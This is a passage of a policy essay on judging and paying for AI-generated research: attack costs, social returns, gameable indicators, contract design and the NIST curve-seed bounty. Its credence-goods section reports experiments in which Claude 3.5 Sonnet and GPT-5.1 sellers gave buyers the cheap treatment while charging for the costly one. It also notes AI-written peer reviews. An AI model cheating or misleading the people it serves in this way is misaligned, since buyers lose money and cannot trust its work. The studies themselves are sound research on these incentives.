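HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer confirm that a message or website is genuine. Its designers meant it to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US government standard. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a much better attack on it. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model use.

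For the smallest keys, the attack reduced the expected work of breaking HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as intended, which removes much of its appeal. Its designers withdrew HAWK from consideration (Wetmore, 2026, *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*).

The chance that this result is right is close to 100%, because anyone can run the attack on a test key and see whether it works. The AES attack cost about as much to find, but nobody can run it in practice, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

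Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the benefit of the attack is the trouble it prevented. To use invented numbers, suppose there was a 20% chance that the government would have adopted HAWK, and a 25% chance that the flaw would then have gone unnoticed until HAWK was in wide use. If replacing it would have cost $500 million, the attack had an expected benefit of $25 million, or 250 times the $100,000 cost of the computing. Even a one in 5,000 chance of preventing a $500 million replacement would cover that cost.

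The 25% is the hardest number to estimate. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would allow an attack, so someone else might soon have looked for such a symmetry, but reviewers had not found it in two rounds. The timing matters as much as the discovery. If someone had published the same attack ten years after HAWK's adoption, its scientific merit would have been the same, but criminals could have used it before companies replaced the scheme.

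### A theorem with no known use

OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's conjecture about points one unit apart has no known use outside mathematics, so its yearly benefit to the public is unknown rather than zero.

Some theorems become useful long after they are proved. Leonhard Euler published a theorem about remainders in 1763, and in 1977 it became part of RSA, an encryption method that later protected internet traffic. Nobody in Euler's lifetime could have predicted this. But RSA also needed computers, so it would probably have arrived at the same time if Euler had proved the theorem 50 years later. By the formula, proving it 50 years earlier would have had almost no practical benefit.

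An AI proof of a theorem like this has a practical benefit only if someone needs the theorem, or a method from its proof, before people would have found it without AI. Many people value mathematical knowledge for its own sake, as they value music or astronomy, and that is also a benefit, though no market price measures it.

### National measures

The social return to research is the benefit to everyone, including people who did not pay for it. In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020), Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers estimated this return for US research as a whole. In their basic calculation, research spending equal to 2.7% of national income permanently raises income by 1.8%. At a discount rate of 5%, that gain is worth 36% of one year's income, or about 13 times the cost of the research. Even with very conservative assumptions, they found it difficult to get an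 average return below $4 per dollar spent.

This is a good argument for funding research, but it concerns the average return on all spending, including testing and engineering. The next thousand AI-written papers could be worth far less if nobody pays to test them.

Research productivity is progress divided by the effort that goes into it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They estimated that research productivity across the US economy halves about every 13 years. Counting researchers makes less sense when one person can run 950 AI agents, so a current version of this measure would have to count effort in money and include the cost of computing.

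National productivity, or output per hour of work, is an even less direct measure of the benefit of research. A result worth $200 million a year adds less than a thousandth of 1% to a $30 trillion economy. A thousand such results over ten years would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth, which is easy to miss among the effects of recessions, investment and the use of AI in ordinary offices. Any effect would also appear long after the discovery, because a drug can take 10 to 15 years to develop. Much of the benefit would never appear, since national output doesn't directly count extra years of health, or what a free database such as AlphaFold's is worth to its users.

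### What the Genesis Mission has promised

The US government has nevertheless set a target at this level. The Department of Energy (2025) leads the Genesis Mission, a program to use AI in science, which aims to double the productivity and impact of US research within ten years. Doubling productivity in ten years requires growth of 7.2% a year. If research productivity is still falling at the rate Bloom and colleagues found, the program has to turn a decline of about 5% a year into growth of 7%. Darío Gil, who directs the program, has applied the target to the country's whole "trillion-dollar-a-year R&D engine" (ExchangeMonitor, *DOE expects Genesis Mission to double R&D productivity over next decade*, 2026).

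Nobody can test whether the target has been met without defining productivity and impact. If the measure were journal submissions, 20% annual growth would double it in under four years, whether or not anyone benefited. IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* urges the department to offer quantifiable outcomes and Congress to require clarity about the program's concrete goals.

Some of the Genesis Mission's narrower goals are easier to check. Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists quantum computers that aren't prone to errors by 2028, commercially viable fusion power plants in the 2030s, and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within a decade. The number of people trained measures effort rather than benefit. A working fusion plant would be an enormous achievement, but companies were trying to build one before the program began, so completing it would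 not show how much the program or AI had contributed.

The department could make that question easier to answer by asking outside experts now to predict when each milestone would be reached without the program. AIP (2026) reports that the department has also published a list of 26 scientific challenges. For some of these, it could use a lottery to choose which qualified laboratories get computing time first.

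### Indicators for different dates

A funder can't wait 15 years to find out whether a program is working, but early indicators don't measure benefit. A small set of measures could provide early feedback and also track the eventual benefit.

| When | Indicator | Main way to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Within a year | Share of attempts that outside experts confirm as genuine advances | Choose easy questions |
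| 1 to 3 years | Number of independent teams that changed their work because of a result | Persuade friendly teams to say they did |
| 3 to 10 years | Success rate in the next real-world test, compared with similar projects without AI | Test only the safest candidates, or relabel projects |
| After 10 years | Measured yearly benefit, multiplied by the years brought forward | Assume the result would otherwise have come very late |
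| Every year | Harms and total spending, including on failures | Charge failures to another budget |

Most of the defenses have to be in place before the work starts. Someone outside the program should choose the questions, and the funder should record which projects count as AI projects before anyone knows how they turn out. At the same stage, experts should forecast when the results would come without AI. For the second indicator, an evaluator can ask each team which experiment it ran because of the result and what it would have done instead.

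By these indicators, AlphaFold does well at one to three years, because it changed which proteins biologists study. AI-designed drugs don't yet show an advantage at three to ten years, because their Phase II success rate is ordinary. Goodhart's law applies to these indicators as well, so paying bonuses for any one of them would make that indicator less reliable.

### Research that nobody can value in advance

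Many scientists would object that this approach is wrong for basic research, because nobody can foresee its uses. A funder who required a forecast of benefits would have rejected Euler's theorem. Researchers also learn to promise benefits when their funding depends on it, so the funder may pass over better research that promises less.

This is right about individual results, and the formula should not decide which theorem someone tries to prove. But it does not justify unlimited spending. A funder can set a budget for basic research based on its high average return, spread the money over many projects, and let specialists choose them on scientific merit. The funder can check afterwards whether the results were correct, new and useful to other researchers without forecasting their practical benefits.

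A funder can also ask how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost. In the example that uses invented prices for the Erdős study, each new result costs $44,000. Such a result is worth its cost if it has at least a one in 1,000 chance of a $44 million benefit. Specialists can discuss whether that is plausible, although they have little evidence for judging a chance this small.

A funder can avoid some of the guesswork by comparing AI with other basic research. The same $44,000 might pay a young mathematician for several months, and the uses of their work would be just as hard to predict. The funder can compare how many advances each approach produces for the money and how many of them other mathematicians build on. The comparison should also count the mathematician's training, which will still be useful after the grant ends.

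## How to pay for research the buyer cannot judge

A funder who has estimated what an advance would be worth still has to decide whether to pay for runs, documents or confirmed results. The choice matters because a seller can profit by doing less work than the buyer thinks. The AI company charged the charity $1,250 for each of its 40 hypotheses. Suppose a thorough search costs the company $1,000 in computing, a hasty one costs $100, and both produce a document of the same length. If the trustees can't tell them apart, the company earns an extra $36,000 by doing all 40 searches hastily. A company that prefers to be thorough may lose the contract to a rival that charges $500 per hypothesis for hasty work.

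### Experiments with human and AI sellers

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) studied this temptation in a game played for real money. Each market had four sellers and four buyers. A buyer was equally likely to have a major or a minor problem, and only the seller could tell which. The major treatment cost the seller 6 and solved either problem, while the minor treatment cost 2 and solved only the minor one. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer, who could instead stay out and keep 1.6.

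With no rules, a selfish seller always gives the minor treatment and charges for the major one. At a price of 8, cheating a buyer who has a major problem earns the seller 6 instead of 2. A buyer who expects this knows that the treatment has a 50% chance of solving the problem, which is worth 5 on average, and should pay at most 3 (prices were whole numbers). The market then produces 12 in total, half of what honest treatment would produce.

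Erlei compared this free market with two rules. Under verifiability, buyers can see which treatment they got, so the seller can't bill for the other one. Under liability, the seller has to solve the problem but can still overcharge. About 300 people in the United States played each role, and roughly 30% of the sellers planned to cheat at least one buyer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, then replaced the human sellers, with instructions to maximize the seller's earnings. The table gives the average combined earnings of four buyers and of four sellers. The ranges cover three versions of the AI seller, each given different data from earlier games.

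| Rule | Buyers' earnings, human sellers | Buyers' earnings, AI sellers | Sellers' earnings, human | Sellers' earnings, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | −0.8 to 3.6 | 3.2 | 5.2 to 10.0 |
| Verifiability | 8.6 | 4.8 to 5.2 | 3.2 | 4.1 to 5.3 |
| Liability | 10.1 | 7.6 to 13.7 | 5.2 | 6.1 to 12.4 |

Four buyers who all stayed out would have earned 6.4, so without liability the AI sellers left buyers worse off than if they had bought nothing. Buyers partly anticipated this, as 44% to 50% of them bought from an AI when there were no rules, compared with 66% from a human.

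In another experiment, human sellers could hand their decisions to the AI and choose its goal, and most did. With no rules and the goals hidden, 53% of buyers went to an AI with a selfish goal and 20% to one set to maximize the joint earnings of buyer and seller. When buyers could see the goals, 11% went to the selfish AI and 58% to the one maximizing joint earnings. Disclosure worked because the experimenter guaranteed that it was true. Erlei expects buyers elsewhere to dismiss such statements unless a regulator enforces them.

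### When AI also does the buying

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play both buyer and seller in the same game. In single-round markets with no rules, AI buyers almost never bought, except from sellers told to maximize joint earnings, who charged less than their costs. When sellers were liable, every buyer bought.

They also ran 16-round markets, with and without reputation. In markets with reputation, buyers could recognize a seller they had dealt with before but couldn't see how that seller had treated anyone else. The table shows the share of the possible gain over staying out that each market achieved. The human figures come from a 2011 laboratory study by Dulleck and colleagues.

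| Rules | Humans | AI sellers with no stated goal | Selfish AI sellers | AI sellers maximizing joint earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free market | 13% | 47% | 50% | 87% |
| Free market with reputation | 14% | 78% | 19% | 85% |
| Verifiability | 34% | 9% | 20% | 95% |
| Verifiability with reputation | 46% | 50% | 35% | 84% |

Verifiability helped humans a great deal. It made the AI markets worse when sellers were selfish or had no stated goal, unless buyers could also recognize sellers, and even then it helped only the markets with selfish sellers. In all four settings, both kinds of seller planned to give the minor treatment to at least 87% of buyers with major problems. The AI buyers kept buying because they looked at prices and ignored what the seller stood to gain. If the minor treatment costs the seller 2 and sells for 4, while the major one costs 6 and sells for 7, the seller earns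 twice as much from the minor one, so a careful buyer would expect to get it.

Sellers who maximized joint earnings did best for the market as a whole, but in the free market they lost money, so a real company could not copy them for long.

These results only partly apply to research. The sellers in the game always knew what was wrong and could fix it, which is why liability worked so well. An AI company can't promise that a drug will help or that a conjecture has a short proof. The buyers also learned their earnings after each round, whereas the charity may never learn whether an untested hypothesis was sound. Each study used only one model, and both models are now old.

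Verifiability is probably a weak safeguard here too. A log proving that the company spent $1,000 on each hypothesis would stop it from billing for work it hadn't done, but wouldn't show whether the work was any good. The simulations also give the trustees a reason not to let an AI agent choose their supplier by price.

### Five ways to pay

| Contract | Who pays for failed attempts | What it tempts the seller to do |
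|---|---|---|
| Pay per run | The buyer | Make cheap or hopeless runs that look thorough |
| Pay per verified result | The seller, who raises the price to cover them | Pick easy questions and aim to pass the check |
| Prize or bounty | Every entrant, including the losers | Hide partial progress and satisfy only the letter of the rules |
| Liability for errors | Whoever the basic contract says, but the seller also pays for harm | Refuse hard questions and hedge every claim |
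| Third-party certification | Usually the buyer | Meet the certifier's criteria and neglect everything else |

Paying per run suits exploratory work, where nobody can guarantee a result. Since the buyer also pays for failed runs, the contract can require the seller to hand over their records.

Paying per verified result works only if the check is reliable. Suppose the charity offers $25,000 for each hypothesis that passes its AI check, which passes 80% of sound hypotheses and 20% of unsound ones. If 5% of the company's hypotheses are sound, 23% pass, so each earns $5,750 on average and costs $1,250 to produce, a profit of $4,500. A rival that writes plausible nonsense for almost nothing makes about $5,000 per hypothesis on average. If the check made no mistakes, the rival would earn nothing and the honest company would just cover its costs. This contract therefore suits proving a theorem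 whose formal statement an independent expert has approved in advance.

Liability for errors works best for things the seller controls, such as whether a cited paper supports the sentence that cites it. Suppose careless citation saves the seller $20 per reference, and an auditor checks a random 5% of references. A penalty above $400 for each bad reference the auditor finds removes the profit from carelessness. Liability for the hypothesis would be too harsh. If sellers had to pay for the damage from acting on an unsound hypothesis, and that damage was $10 million, no sensible company would sell hypotheses of which 95% are unsound. A small company might sell them anyway and go bankrupt at the first claim.

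Certification leaves the judging to a third party, but buyers still have to understand the certificate. *AI as a Credence Good* models two companies that choose between high and low quality. A high-quality company can buy a truthful certificate, but only some users can interpret it. If too few can, both companies may sell low quality, even though society would be better off with one high-quality provider.

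Suppose a better report costs $300 more to produce, and buyers who understand the certificate would pay $800 more for it. If the certificate costs $20,000 and 20 buyers understand it, the company gains $10,000 from them, which is less than the certificate costs. With 60 such buyers it gains $30,000, and certification is profitable. A standard format that more people can read could therefore do more good than a more detailed certificate. In the model, minimum quality standards act directly but bluntly, while liability makes low quality more expensive to supply. Certification, standards and liability can't simply replace one another.

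The buyer should also ask who pays the certifier. One that depends on sellers for its fees has a reason to be lenient.

### The bounty for the elliptic-curve seeds

Prizes work best when an answer is hard to find and easy to check. Much of the web's encryption uses a few elliptic curves, mathematical formulas that NIST, the US standards agency, published in 2000. Each curve's details came from an arbitrary number called a seed. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected it of choosing ones that produced curves it could break. According to the usual story, the NSA mathematician Jerry Solinas made the seeds by running sentences such as "Jerry deserves a raise" through a scrambling function, and then forgot the sentences.

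In 2023 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda and a group of colleagues offered $12,288 for the origin of five NIST elliptic curve seeds, or three times as much if the winner gave it to charity. Valsorda set out the terms in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*. Half the money would go to the first person to explain any one of the seeds, and half to the first to explain all five. The sponsors would accept almost any method, and promised six months' notice before canceling or lowering the bounty so that nobody already searching would feel cheated.

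A team of ten at Anthropic claimed the full bounty in October 2026. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reports that an employee gave an internal version of Claude the problem without mentioning the forgotten sentences, and that Claude solved it in under 30 minutes. The NSA's program had generated the seeds without using any sentences. It read the time from a computer's clock, used it to start an ordinary random-number generator, and tried the output 20 bytes at a time until it found a seed that gave a valid curve. For the curve called P-256, the clock showed 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, and the program used the 1,842nd candidate.

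In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes checking the answer by writing his own version of the program. A match by luck is practically impossible because the number of possible seeds has 49 digits, while 7,000 candidates for each of the roughly 63 million seconds in two years make only about 440 billion possibilities.

The method also produces valid seeds that NIST never published, about as many as it did publish, and nobody knows why the NSA passed over them. Valsorda calculates that even if the NSA had freely picked the time and any of the first 16 valid candidates, it would have had only about a billion choices. That is far too few for the sabotage method two cryptographers described in 2017.

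The announcement offered the money for the "pre-seeds", the inputs that someone had scrambled to make the seeds. These did not exist, so the winners did not, strictly, deliver what it had asked for. Valsorda could have refused to pay on those grounds, but paid in full. According to *A Good Day for Cryptography* (Robinson, 2026), the team had the tripled sum of $36,864 sent to the Internet Security Research Group, a nonprofit that runs the free encryption service Let's Encrypt. Sponsors can avoid such disputes by describing the test an answer must pass rather than the form they expect it to take. Here, the test would have been whether a procedure reproduces the five seeds.

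The prize suited this question because the seeds must have come from somewhere, anyone could look up the target numbers, and a programmer could test any proposed answer on an ordinary computer. The sponsors paid nothing for failed guesses, so the people who made them bore the expense. The money probably mattered little to a company that gave it away, but the announcement may have helped by collecting the targets and the known facts in one place. The result had modest value. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) says readers don't need to do anything differently and most researchers already trusted the curves.

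### Why the charity should not offer a prize

Suppose the charity offered $500,000 for an existing drug that helps its patients. To judge 40 entries properly, it would need 40 trials at $1 million each. If entrants had to pay for the trials themselves, a company whose entries succeed 5% of the time would spend an average of $20 million per success, forty times the prize. If no such drug exists, all the entrants would lose their money. The charity could instead give a smaller prize for the most convincing document, but it would be paying for persuasive writing.

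The charity would do better to make a small payment on delivery and pay a large bonus for success. It could pay $250 for each hypothesis, send those that pass three independent checks to a trial, and pay a bonus for each drug the trial shows to work. About 2.6% of the hypotheses would be sound and reach a trial. If trial results were always correct, a bonus of $39,000 would give the company the same average of $1,250 per hypothesis that it earns now. A company selling nonsense would average little more than $250 per hypothesis.

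The charity would probably owe about one bonus for every 40 hypotheses. It would have to set the money aside at the start, because the company has no reason to trust a promise that a small charity may be unable to keep years later. The company would also want extra money for the wait and the risk. The bonus would be worth nothing to the company unless somebody had agreed to fund the trials.

### Disclosure and failed attempts

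A careful contract protects one buyer, while other remedies are meant to make a whole field easier to judge. Disclosure is the cheapest of these. The Leiden Declaration of June 2026 calls for disclosure of the AI tools and computing used in research. If laboratories also reported the number of attempts, readers could work out how often a system succeeds.

The main objection to disclosure is that outsiders can rarely confirm what a laboratory reports. A laboratory that runs its own machines can leave out most of its failures, which makes honest laboratories look worse than dishonest ones. Disclosure also takes a larger share of poorer researchers' budgets. A large laboratory's software can log every run automatically, while someone working on a borrowed account may have to reconstruct the figures by hand. If readers come to see a large computing bill as a sign of serious work, researchers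 who can't afford one will be at a further disadvantage. A short form with fields for the tool, the number of attempts and the approximate cost would reduce the burden, but it wouldn't reduce the temptation to lie.

Publishing failed attempts can save other people money. If ten teams would each spend $50,000 testing the same useless drug, a report from the first could save the other nine a total of $450,000. However, AI agents could produce millions of failures, and many would show only that a weak method didn't work. Researchers might abandon good ideas because an agent had tested them badly. A searchable record would be more useful than a paper for each failure, if it included the question, the method, the money spent and how likely the test was to detect a real effect. OpenAI could start with a spreadsheet of the roughly 3,600 problems on which its model reported no progress.

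### Submission fees

A journal could also charge authors for its reviewers' time. In Achim's model, a fee that rises with a paper's scope can replace the effort that used to deter weak researchers from imitating ambitious work. In the earlier example, imitation was worth 10 units to a weak researcher, and each experiment took only 0.2 units of effort with AI. Requiring five experiments and a fee worth 9 units would make imitation unprofitable, and a reviewer would need only five hours instead of 50. Achim shows that, with two types of researcher, such fees can lead to the same decisions as if the editor could see quality directly, provided production takes little enough effort.

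A submission fee measures willingness to pay, which depends on wealth as well as on confidence in the work. A $500 fee is trivial to a laboratory with a $1 million grant, but could be more than a month's salary for a scientist in a poor country. If journals waive the fee for authors from poorer countries, careless authors elsewhere can avoid it by recruiting a co-author there. It would be fairer to refund the fee whenever reviewers find the work sound, even if they don't think it important enough to publish. Careful authors would then get their money back, though some couldn't afford to pay it upfront.

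Other researchers have studied limits on the number of papers each person may submit. A limit of three a year restricts rich and poor authors equally, but it also stops an excellent researcher from submitting a fourth good paper, and teams can get around it by taking turns as the submitting author.

### Research that is cheaper to check

Authors could also make their work easier to check. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) points out that an author organizes an argument once, while every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it from the prose. Ma proposes that authors publish each paper with a "blueprint", a diagram that lists the claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions separately and shows which support or contradict one another. The idea comes from a tool that divides a long proof into small pieces, so that many people can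 formalize it in Lean at the same time.

For one of the charity's hypotheses, a blueprint might connect the claim "this drug slows the disease" to three others: that the drug blocks a protein, that the protein drives the disease, and that a safe dose reaches the right organ. A pharmacist could check the third without reading the rest. If a blueprint takes the author 10 hours and saves each of 20 readers two hours, the field saves a net 30 hours.

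An AI system can produce a plausible blueprint as easily as a plausible paper, with arrows from evidence that doesn't support the claim. Such an arrow is at least easier to test than a paragraph, because it shows exactly what is supposed to support what. Preparing a blueprint also takes expert judgment, which burdens a researcher working alone more than a big team. Ma's proposal concerns only whether the evidence supports the claims, so readers would still have to find out whether the result is new or important.

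### Public money for checks

Checking a research result can benefit many people who didn't pay for the check. If a $50,000 replication is worth $10,000 to each of 20 laboratories, it is worth $200,000 in total, but none of them would buy it alone. This is a standard argument for public funding.

Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, propose organizing the work around a shared record in which each check is tied to a specific claim and version of a paper. Its labels would distinguish eight levels, from a note on relevance to successful use in practice, so that a dozen quick endorsements couldn't outweigh one detailed audit. Checkers would record their own judgment before seeing anyone else's, and could list their checks as publications.

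The record would also rank the checks still to be done. The suggested score rises with the claim's uncertainty, importance and neglect, the checker's independence and relevant skills, and how much the check would add. It falls with the cost of the check. A claim that is rated ten times as uncertain as another and costs twice as much to check would score five times as high, if the two were otherwise alike. Somebody has to estimate all these quantities, and Zong and Zhang leave that to pilot projects.

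A checker paid per report may be tempted to have an AI write it. Ma cites a finding that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for one major AI conference. A funder could include papers with known errors, without telling the checkers, and stop paying those who miss too many of the errors. The funder should also pay the same fee whether a paper passes or fails.

A more serious objection is that public money could subsidize careless producers. A company that expects the government to check its manuscripts has less reason to check them before release, and could use up the whole budget with one batch. The funder could require large producers to pay into a fund that chooses who checks their work, and keep public money for authors who can't pay. An unknown researcher in a poor country could then get a correct result confirmed without paying a fee.
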